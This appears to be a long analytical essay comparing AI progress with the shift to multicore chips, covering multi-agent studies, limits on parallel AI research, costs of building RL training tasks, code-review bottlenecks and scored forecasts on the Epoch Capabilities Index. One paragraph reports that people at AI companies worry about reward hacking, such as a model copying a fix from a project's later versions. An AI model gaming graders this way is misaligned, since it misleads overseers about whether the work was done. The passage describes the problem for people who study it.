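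Dependence between steps may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Single agents exceeded that level in planning but not in financial analysis. But they did even better at office work than at planning, and using teams made little difference to office work, so the serial nature of the planning tasks was probably the main reason teams did worse on them.

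A later version of the study added software repair and command-line tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. Teams did 2–15% worse than a single agent at software repair, and between 2% better and 19% worse on command-line tasks. These results are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. On average across the whole study, teams did almost the same as a single agent.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The paper's later version explains that these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, so the widely reported 17.2 is easy to misread as a comparison of failure rates. The teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

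The models in these experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better. The experiments also measured success on a fixed budget, not speed. A team that succeeds no more often than a single agent may still finish sooner, and speed was the main reason for dividing programs among cores.

Coordination overhead grows with the size of a team, as it does with the number of processors in Gunther's formula. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents that built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better than teams on questions that require several linked facts, when both were allowed the same amount of thinking.

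### How many AI researchers can work at once

These limits matter for a common forecast that once AI systems can do AI research, companies could run millions of them to develop better AI, which would then do better research. Standard economic models of this process allow for diminishing returns but assume that, with enough researchers, progress could be arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) disputes that assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

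Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. Repeating the same research is also mostly worthless, unlike building a second copy of a robot, because two teams that design the same robot produce only one design.

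Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. The scarcer of the two, researchers or tools, limits effective research. If a company has 100,000 AI researchers but can use only 20,000 productively at once, another 100,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

Suppose research would speed up without limit in a standard model. What happens in Trammell's depends on how fast the tools improve:

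- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research grows, progress still explodes, just as the standard model predicts.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

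In AI research, experiments limit how many researchers are useful because a training run contains steps that have to happen in order. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires something like faster chips. Coordination also limits how many are useful. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and share their records instantly. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

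Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. The results would show at what group size more agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes. The time is fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, and that slowdown would otherwise look like a failure of coordination.

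Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between fields of research and between research and the wider economy. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough. Trammell claims only that past growth rates are not enough to predict an explosion, not that one is unlikely.

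### Where Amdahl's law applies to AI research

Amdahl's law applies literally to a fixed project with a known serial part. Suppose developing a new training method takes 100 days, with 30 spent on training runs that have to follow one another and 70 on design, programming and analysis that agents can share. The project still takes at least 30 days however many agents work on it, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of about 3.3.

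Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes the same calculation for science as a whole. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by only about 65%. Duraisamy acknowledges that this assumes the bottlenecks stay the same. That assumption is often reasonable for a single project, but not for all of science over many years.

Researchers can choose projects to suit the workers they have. With thousands of agents, a company might replace one long series of large training runs with hundreds of small experiments that don't depend on each other. Gustafson made the same point about computers when he argued that people use larger ones for larger jobs. This approach works only if the small experiments are informative, and some questions about large models may need large runs.

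Amdahl's law can also overestimate the speedup from adding agents, because it assumes that the divisible work splits perfectly. Agents that don't know what the others are doing may make the same discovery several times. In the 100-day example, ten agents would cut the total to 37 days only if none of them repeated another's work.

The serial steps can become faster too. If better chips cut the training runs from 30 days to 15, the maximum speedup doubles to 6.7. Liu and colleagues call for more hardware designed for serial speed, such as Cerebras's very large chips, which keep memory close to the cores. Clock speeds are hard to raise, but much of the delay in writing a token comes from moving the model's parameters out of memory, and chip designers have more room to reduce that delay.

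Developers can also shorten the chain of reasoning. In 2025, a newer OpenAI model matched an earlier model's FrontierMath score with far fewer tokens. A chipmaker in 2005 had no comparable way to remove serial steps from its customers' programs.

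## Who has to adapt when AI improves in a new way

When chips went multicore, every software maker had to divide its own programs among the cores, and many were slow to do it. Businesses that build products on language models had much less adapting to do in the move to reinforcement learning (RL). The companies that train the models and the people who check the models' output did most of the work.

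### New models in old products

A typical AI product sends text to a language model over the internet and gets text back. Each request includes the model's name, so a developer can often switch to a newer model by changing that name. The rest of the program doesn't depend on whether the new model improved through pretraining or through RL.

Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provide some evidence that users receive these gains without much effort. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counted commits, or sets of changes saved to a project, by developers who adopted the agent within three weeks of its release. The gain in commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025.

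Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better models rather than to practice with the tool. Early users of GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 only completed lines of code, showed no such growth while the model behind it stayed the same. Practice may still explain part of the rise, because the data end only a few weeks after the release of Opus 4.5 and an agent takes more learning than autocomplete.

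*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence at a single software company that gains came from practice than that they came automatically with new models. Developers' output grew with the amount they had used AI, and AI users did not clearly pull ahead of colleagues working without it after any of three model releases. The comparison after releases is weak evidence against automatic gains, because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last one.

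Users did have to accept longer waits and larger bills. A product that suggests the next word as someone types can't pause for a minute of reasoning, so its maker has to keep a fast model or redesign the product. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Output per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so each piece of work cost more than ten times as much in AI fees.

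A model that acts also needs software to run its commands, show it the results and limit what it can access. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) predicts that fairly simple improvements to this software will make existing models significantly more useful. Other companies have to cooperate too. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how Amazon kept OpenAI's shopping agent off its site, where an agent shopping for its user would skip the advertisements.

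### Building tasks that a program can grade

Pretraining could use text already on the internet. RL needs tasks with a reliable way to score each attempt, and Kourabi and Patel report that companies have to build most of these tasks from scratch.

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and their start-up suppliers about this work, nine in interviews and nine in writing. The suppliers build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. One task would be to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader would compare with a correct one.

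A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task. At that rate, ten thousand tasks at $1,000 each would cost $10 million to make and $24 million to train on. If a task is faulty, the money spent on making it and training on it is wasted.

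After mathematics, programming is the easiest field to supply with tasks, because developers have left millions of problems online together with tests for the solutions. One automated method, SWE-rebench, began with 450,000 changes to public software. Among other requirements, it kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed afterwards. This left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. In other fields, the companies hire specialists such as doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write the tasks, the expected solutions and the scoring rules.

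The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to repair a program may look through the project's later versions and copy the repair. Designers need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them, and one founder called it the "number one bottleneck".

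Fields without clear right answers are harder still. Even in programming, only some of the solutions that pass the tests are well designed. A company can have another model grade the work against a list of criteria, or train the model to imitate good examples, which requires no grader. Neither method gives the dependable score that made RL work so well in mathematics. One founder also said that training on mathematics carries over poorly to other skills, so a company can't train only on the easy subjects and expect the model to improve at the rest.

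This fits the uneven results that Greenblatt of Redwood Research described in April 2026. On tasks that are easy to check, AI could often do work that would take the best human experts months. It had made much less progress on tasks such as original forecasting about the future of AI. The interviews can't show how long this gap will last. Some interviewees sell environments and benefit from the belief that AI companies need many more of them. Better pretraining could also improve skills that RL trains poorly.

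Even so, this arrangement spreads the work more efficiently than multicore did. An AI company can reuse an environment for later models, and every product that runs on those models may benefit. The drawback is that a few companies choose which skills to train. A law firm whose work they neglect is like someone in 2006 whose software supplier had not rewritten its program for multicore chips, though the firm may still gain from general improvements.

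### More code than people can review

Once a model can do one part of a job quickly, people have to do the other parts fast enough to keep up. This is easiest to see in software development because developers record most of their work.

The company in He and colleagues' study sells software to businesses and gave its programmers AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

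Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change in output among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. The remaining growth occurred among all developers at the same time, and the comparison can't show whether AI caused that too.

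Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers don't seem to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

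Reviewing did not keep pace. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses faults that surface slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain.

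The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

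Demirer and colleagues followed work further, from lines of code to finished software, using public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active exactly a year earlier. Non-users from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison because some were probably using AI privately. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

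| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The study's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases (versions of a program packaged for users), add together the effects of successive tools. The commit figure includes another 34% from agents that work unattended.

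To explain the decline from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues use a formula in which each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort:

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and G is the factor by which the next stage's output grows if people put in no more effort there. The constants are chosen to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. With unlimited code, G is only 1.59. After all five steps, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%.

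Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the maximum this formula gives for a tool that only writes code. The agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves towards the finished product as AI improves, so the gap between code and releases may narrow.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spread of coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them. The developer figures are limited too, since they cover only public projects, and the release comparison excludes most developers because they had published no release in the weeks before adopting the tool.

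*The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) compares a developer who supervises many agents to Python's global interpreter lock. The agents can all work at once, but decisions that need a real understanding of the program have to wait for one person. Osmani recommends running only as many agents as that person can properly review, usually in the low single digits, and having the agents run tests to show that the routine parts of their work are correct.

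### From faster engineering to faster AI progress

The same limit applies inside AI companies. Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the research staff's work, and developing better methods also requires experiments, which use a lot of computation. Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60–80% of progress to better methods, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

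Amdahl's law shows what share of the work these figures imply. If engineering accounts for a share p of the time needed for a given advance, the overall speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/1.6)

If S is 1.15, p is about 35%, and if S is 1.2, p is about 44%. With those shares fixed, faster engineering would have the following effects.

| Engineering speedup | AI progress if p is 35% | AI progress if p is 44% |
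|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.15 times | 1.20 times |
| 4 times | 1.36 times | 1.49 times |
| Unlimited | 1.54 times | 1.79 times |

These ceilings are less firm than they look. Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another, whereas engineers at an AI company write code while experiments run. They can also use cheap engineering to save computation, for example by making training software more efficient. If AI begins to choose and interpret experiments well, those steps will speed up as well as engineering.

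The 1.6 is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, in which the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. The company's engineers were also producing eight times as much code per day, but Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the fourfold figure because an earlier study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

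Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose an engineer has AI make 20 charts that would have taken two days by hand. Without AI, the engineer would have made only the two most useful ones, so the real gain is much less than two days. Greenblatt instead asks what speedup, without AI, would be worth as much to engineers as the AI tools are. That is the better question for a forecast, though nobody has measured the answer directly. Newer models have probably raised that speedup since April.

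### Human judgement as the serial part

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes human judgement the serial part of a general model. A job consists of many small decisions. Some are routine, and the AI can infer what the person wants. The rest are novel, and the person has to specify them. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the job. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, then

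human effort = (ν + c) × number of decisions

where ν is the share of novel decisions and c covers the other work. A job twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but in this model it can't make effort grow more slowly than the job unless the person has nothing left to do. Liang acknowledges that the straight-line relation follows almost directly from the assumptions.

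In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and a job of 1,000 decisions takes about 840 units of human effort. With a more capable AI that makes fewer mistakes and corrects most of them itself, the job takes 360 units. But the simulation keeps the novel share at 30%, so 300 of those units go on specifying novel decisions. If the better AI also reduced that share to 10%, the total would fall to about 136.

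Liang expects more tasks to become routine as models improve, and assumes only that the share that isn't routine, ν, stays fixed during a single job. Evidence suggests that ν does fall from one model to the next. Anthropic reported that Claude Code went from about 10 actions between human inputs to about 20 in six months. At that rate, a job of 1,000 actions would need 50 inputs instead of 100. Human effort still grows in proportion to the length of the job, as Liang predicts, but if the number of inputs halved three more times, the same job would need only about six. The number of actions between inputs is an imperfect measure of ν, since people may also step in less because they trust the tool more or are working on easier jobs.

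AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics in October 2026, so the model's claim that AI does not speed up exploration at the frontier of knowledge now looks wrong for mathematics. Liang had allowed for an exception in fields where a machine can check new results. In those fields, a person can state the goal once and leave the search to the AI.

Liang's argument is stronger where people discover what they want only as the work proceeds. Someone might ask an agent to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The agent may propose an app that might not be legal, or one the owner could not support, and the owner then has to make choices that the instruction left open. A more capable model can guess many of these preferences, but it may still have to ask about the ones that matter most.

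### Faster adoption than multicore

Programmers took up AI tools quickly. By the end of 2024, they were using AI to help write roughly a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Coding agents came into wide use in the first half of 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of public commits on GitHub. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. By comparison, Python's first experimental version without its global lock came almost twenty years after dual-core desktop chips arrived.

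That comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI, because dual-core chips also sold quickly, but software was slow to use the second core. Using an AI tool every day is more like owning such a chip, and producing finished work that people want is closer to keeping the second core busy. By that measure, adaptation has been slower with AI than its adoption suggests, though still faster than it was for most desktop software. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to double its pull requests and was still changing how it reviewed them.

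Old software is again among the hardest to improve. At that company, AI use raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also use more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

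## What forecasts from the precedent got right and wrong

Forecasters have predicted the growth of resources better than the gains from them. Chipmakers correctly expected transistor counts to keep growing, but wrongly expected clock speeds to keep rising too. Epoch AI correctly expected reinforcement learning to run out of room to grow cheaply, but the slower progress it thought might follow had not appeared by late 2026.

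### Ten gigahertz and a thousand cores

In December 2000, Intel announced an experimental transistor much smaller than any it was selling. The company said that within five to ten years this would lead to processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. Many people expected 10 GHz by 2005, which fit the recent trend. Intel's fastest desktop chip went from 200 MHz in mid-1996 to 2 GHz in August 2001, and at that pace it would have reached 10 GHz in early 2005.

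Intel met its target for transistors with a dual-core desktop chip released in January 2008, which had 410 million of them. But the chip ran at about 3 GHz and typically needed slightly more than a volt, so it missed the targets for clock speed and voltage. Those targets depended on Dennard scaling, which had broken down, whereas the transistor target depended only on Moore's law continuing. Even in 2005, after Intel had cancelled its 4 GHz chip, the semiconductor industry expected in its roadmap that clock speeds would exceed 10 GHz by 2008. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip could briefly reach 6.2 GHz.

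The Berkeley researchers who described the "Brick Wall" in 2006 knew that clock speeds had stalled, and they expected the number of cores to double with each manufacturing generation instead. They urged designers to aim for thousands of cores per chip, because many simple cores do more work per watt than a few complex ones. Cisco's internet routers already used a chip with 188 cores. If desktop chips had started with two cores in 2006 and doubled that every two years, they would have had 1,024 in 2024.

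| Chip on sale in 2024 | Cores |
|---|---|
| Intel's largest mainstream desktop processor | 24, of which 16 are small |
| AMD's largest server processor | 192 |
| Nvidia's fastest graphics card for games | 16,384 by Nvidia's count, 512 by a stricter one |

Nvidia counts every arithmetic unit as a core. These units work in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction on different data, so only the 512 groups can follow separate instructions.

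The Berkeley forecast was off by a factor of about 40 for desktop processors and 5 for servers. For graphics chips, it was right by the manufacturer's count and about half right by the stricter one. The researchers also chose machine learning as one of the fields whose calculations future chips should suit, which was a good choice for 2006.

Forecasters had hoped for chips with many cores that could run all kinds of software, but that kind of chip did not succeed. Intel introduced one in 2012, the Xeon Phi, with about 60 simple cores, and gave up on the line before the end of the decade. Graphics chips were better for work that could easily be split into parallel tasks, and ordinary processors with a few large cores were better for most other work.

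### Rivals to multicore

In the late 1990s Intel had far more money invested in another way to speed up processors than in multicore, though multicore looks inevitable now. In 1994 it had begun work with Hewlett-Packard on the chips later called Itanium. While a program runs, an ordinary core uses a lot of circuitry to find instructions it can execute together. With Itanium, the compiler marked these instructions in advance, so the core could use its transistors for more adders and multipliers. In 1997 the market research firm IDC forecast that yearly Itanium server sales would reach $38 billion by 2001, but in 2004 they were about $1.4 billion.

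Itanium's compiler had to plan the order of instructions without knowing how long each would take. A value might arrive from the cache in a few cycles or take far longer from main memory. An ordinary core can run other instructions during the delay, but Itanium had to follow the compiler's plan. It did well on regular numerical work and badly on programs full of branches. It also ran existing PC software slowly. AMD offered customers an easier alternative in 2003 by extending the old PC instruction set, and Intel copied the extension the next year. Itanium went dual-core in 2006, and Intel shipped the last Itanium chips in 2021.

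Automatic parallelising compilers had an even longer history, and they work on simple loops. If a program adds two columns of numbers row by row, the compiler can give each core some of the rows. It can't simply do that if each row's total depends on the row above, and in many real programs it can't determine whether such a dependency exists. One of the SPEC integer tests, a simulation of a quantum computer, had such a simple main loop that compilers spread it over every core, which raised its score enough to distort the suite's average. Few ordinary programs benefited in this way.

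A third idea, transactional memory, was meant to make parallel programs easier to write. Maurice Herlihy and Eliot Moss proposed a hardware version in 1993. The programmer marks a block of code, and the system runs it without a lock but undoes the work and starts again if another thread has interfered. In the earlier visitor-counter example, both threads would read 5, the first would write 6, and the system would make the second start again, read 6 and write 7.

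Transactional memory was hard to make fast and safe. Software versions must track what each thread reads and writes, which often takes more time than it saves, and no system can undo a message that a program has sent. Sun Microsystems built the feature into a processor called Rock, which it never sold. Intel added it to its chips in 2013, found a fault the next year and had to disable it in the affected models. Intel later disabled it on many others for security reasons. A few programming languages, such as Haskell, still support transactional memory.

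Some experts still doubted multicore chips after they had become common in desktop computers. In 2008 the computer scientist Donald Knuth said he would not be surprised if multithreading turned out to be a bigger flop than Intel's Itanium. Measurements of desktop software over the next few years partly supported his doubts.

With multicore, a chipmaker could copy a core it already had, and customers' old programs still ran. These practical advantages didn't follow from the physics of heat, so someone who correctly foresaw in 1997 that single cores would run into trouble could still have bet on Itanium instead of multicore.

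### The index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient test of the AI forecasts. Epoch AI has found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If it had kept rising at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, it would have been about 146 in November 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025.

The size of the change doesn't depend much on how Epoch AI divides the data. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. It also found that the length of tasks models can complete, a separate measure from the research organisation METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

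Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the trend for reasoning models but caution that it is "just one data point". The trend line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the expected range. If the trend had not changed, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty.

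Revisions to the scores can also create or remove an apparent acceleration. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, almost exactly on the trend for its September release. By November, Epoch AI's score for it was 169, nearly four points above the trend. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method by then, but the change moved the scores of strong models by only about a point on average.

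Progress has been less steady than a single yearly figure suggests.

| Period | Record at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 136.6 to 147.1 | 18 |
| April to October 2025 | 147.1 to 150.3 | 7 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 150.3 to 161.7 | 21 |
| April to November 2026 | 161.7 to 174 | 22 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points, so part of the unevenness is noise. Still, anyone who checked in October 2025 would have had good reason to think that progress in reasoning models was already slowing.

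### Scoring the AI forecasts

SemiAnalysis, the only one of these forecasters to use the history of processors, predicted in December 2024 that AI's overall progress would hold up because developers could combine several scaling laws. The index supports this. Progress continued at more than twice the rate of the older models, and pretraining, which SemiAnalysis had treated as slowing rather than finished, began contributing more again in 2026. But the forecast included no number or date, so a much weaker result would also have fit.

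The use of AI in AI research may also explain some of the recent progress. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's work on research probably explained most of the increase.

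Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR is right, SemiAnalysis was correct about the total but its three scaling laws leave out an important part of the explanation.

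In May 2025, Epoch AI made the more specific forecast that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" once RL training used as much computation as the largest training runs of any kind. Those runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while RL training for DeepSeek's R1 had taken an estimated 6 × 10²³. But OpenAI had used ten times as much computation to train o3 to reason as it had for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1. At that rate, RL would soon catch up with the largest runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year.

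If RL compute starts at R1's level and grows tenfold every three to five months, while the largest training runs start at 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fourfold a year, RL catches up after about 8 to 15 months. This estimate is fairly robust because RL compute grows so fast. If the figure for R1 is five times too high, catching up takes only two to five months longer.

This part of the forecast seems to have come true, possibly early, since by July 2025 xAI had apparently spent as much on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4. But the best score on the index rose by 14.6 points between April 2025 and April 2026, in line with the trend, and then rose faster.

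Epoch AI had allowed for this, writing that reasoning models might keep improving quickly after the growth in computation slowed if better data and methods had caused most of their progress. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* dropped that possibility by changing "may" to "will" in its headline, and that prediction was wrong. Epoch AI's original forecast is hard to score because it used "may" without a probability.

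In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5. This prediction followed from the earlier forecast, because cheap growth in RL was about to end and OpenAI was about to get the chips for larger runs, including those in a large new cluster in Abilene, Texas.

GPT-6 Astra arrived a year later. OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That makes the run larger than the one for GPT-4.5, also an OpenAI model, so the forecast was right, and for roughly the reasons Epoch AI gave. The number of chips doesn't show how much larger the run was, because that also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run. It doesn't show how much of the increase went to pretraining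 either. Epoch AI had expected that either pretraining or RL could account for the increase.

It is too early to judge Ord's main forecast, made in 2026, that progress would slow appreciably from 2027. Ord estimated that RL had room for roughly one more tenfold increase before it matched pretraining, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. Ord also expected a little slowing in 2026, which looks wrong so far, since the best score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 eleven months later.

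Ord also argued that benchmarks might miss a slowdown because longer thinking can keep scores rising while each gain becomes more expensive. A fair test in 2027 would therefore compare models at equal cost per answer. The ordinary trend would add 14 points over the year, so a rise of seven or less, without an offsetting fall in costs, would be good evidence for Ord's view.

A rising index also doesn't show that models have become equally good at everything people want from them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. When Astra came out, it set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If the newer methods mainly improve skills that benchmarks measure well,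 the index will overstate how well the forecast of continued progress has done.

### Why one recovery is weak evidence

People cite multicore chips because the industry found a way to keep improving. They rarely mention airliners, whose cruising speed has hardly changed since the first successful jets of the late 1950s. Concorde carried passengers more than twice as fast from 1976, but it used too much fuel and cost too much to run, and airlines retired it in 2003. People can find a reassuring precedent whether such recoveries are common or rare.

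If you have no idea how often stalled technologies recover, and consider every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, your best estimate of the chance that the next one will recover is 50%. If you then draw one past stall at random from a complete list and find that it ended in recovery, your estimate should rise to two thirds, because such a draw is more likely if recoveries are common. But if someone searched the list for a recovery and showed you the result, your estimate should barely change, because on a long list the search would have succeeded at almost any recovery rate above zero.

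Nobody has a complete list of recoveries, and one would be hard to make because what counts as a recovery depends on the measure. Multicore chips, for example, brought a recovery in total computing power but hardly any for single-threaded programs.

Successive stalls in one field are a somewhat better sample, because nobody picked them individually. Around 1990, IBM's mainframes reached their own heat limit with an older kind of transistor. IBM switched to the cooler kind used in personal computers. Its first mainframe processors of that kind, in 1994, were slower than the old ones, and later models took several years to catch up. Computing has therefore got past such a limit more than once. But people study computing partly because it kept improving, so this sample is also biased by selection.

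The details of a precedent may be more useful than the fact that it ended well. Multicore chips were already on sale in servers when desktop chips hit the power wall, and OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, before its Orion model disappointed. In both cases, someone could have examined the replacement in advance. A replacement that can already be examined is better evidence about a future stall than how often past stalls were overcome.

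### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

Some sceptics accept that AI companies got past one slowdown but think that language models will eventually reach a limit. They think only a new paradigm could overcome it, meaning a change as fundamental as the invention of the language model. They often conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as people in every field, must be far away. In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that this doesn't follow even if the sceptics are right about the limit.

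Alexander's estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In a common version, if the current paradigm is *a* years old, the chance that a new one replaces it within the next *t* years is

P = t / (a + t)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance that they will be replaced within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, the broader approach that Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding periods are sixteen years and about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough of this size should put a 25% chance on that breakthrough coming in the next three to five years. Many people who think language models will be enough expect AGI in about the same time.

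The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, so a new idea would also need time to become useful. Alexander replies that most of those years went into building larger systems, which companies now have. He also expects the search for a new idea to be quick. Companies have little reason to risk an untested approach while the current one works, but if it stopped working, they would try the many proposals they already have. He expects that after a few months of confusion, progress would resume where it had left off.

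In the replies on Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that Lindy's law makes a statistical argument from a single data point. Another found it strange that the expected wait grows with every year in which nothing happens. A third replied with the example of a player waiting for a rare item in a video game. If the player doesn't know how rare the item is, a long wait without success is a reason to expect a longer one. The second reader accepted this but said AI is different because we know the dates of earlier breakthroughs, and the gaps between them have been shrinking. The next one would then be likely to come sooner, if the recent breakthroughs are as important as the older ones.

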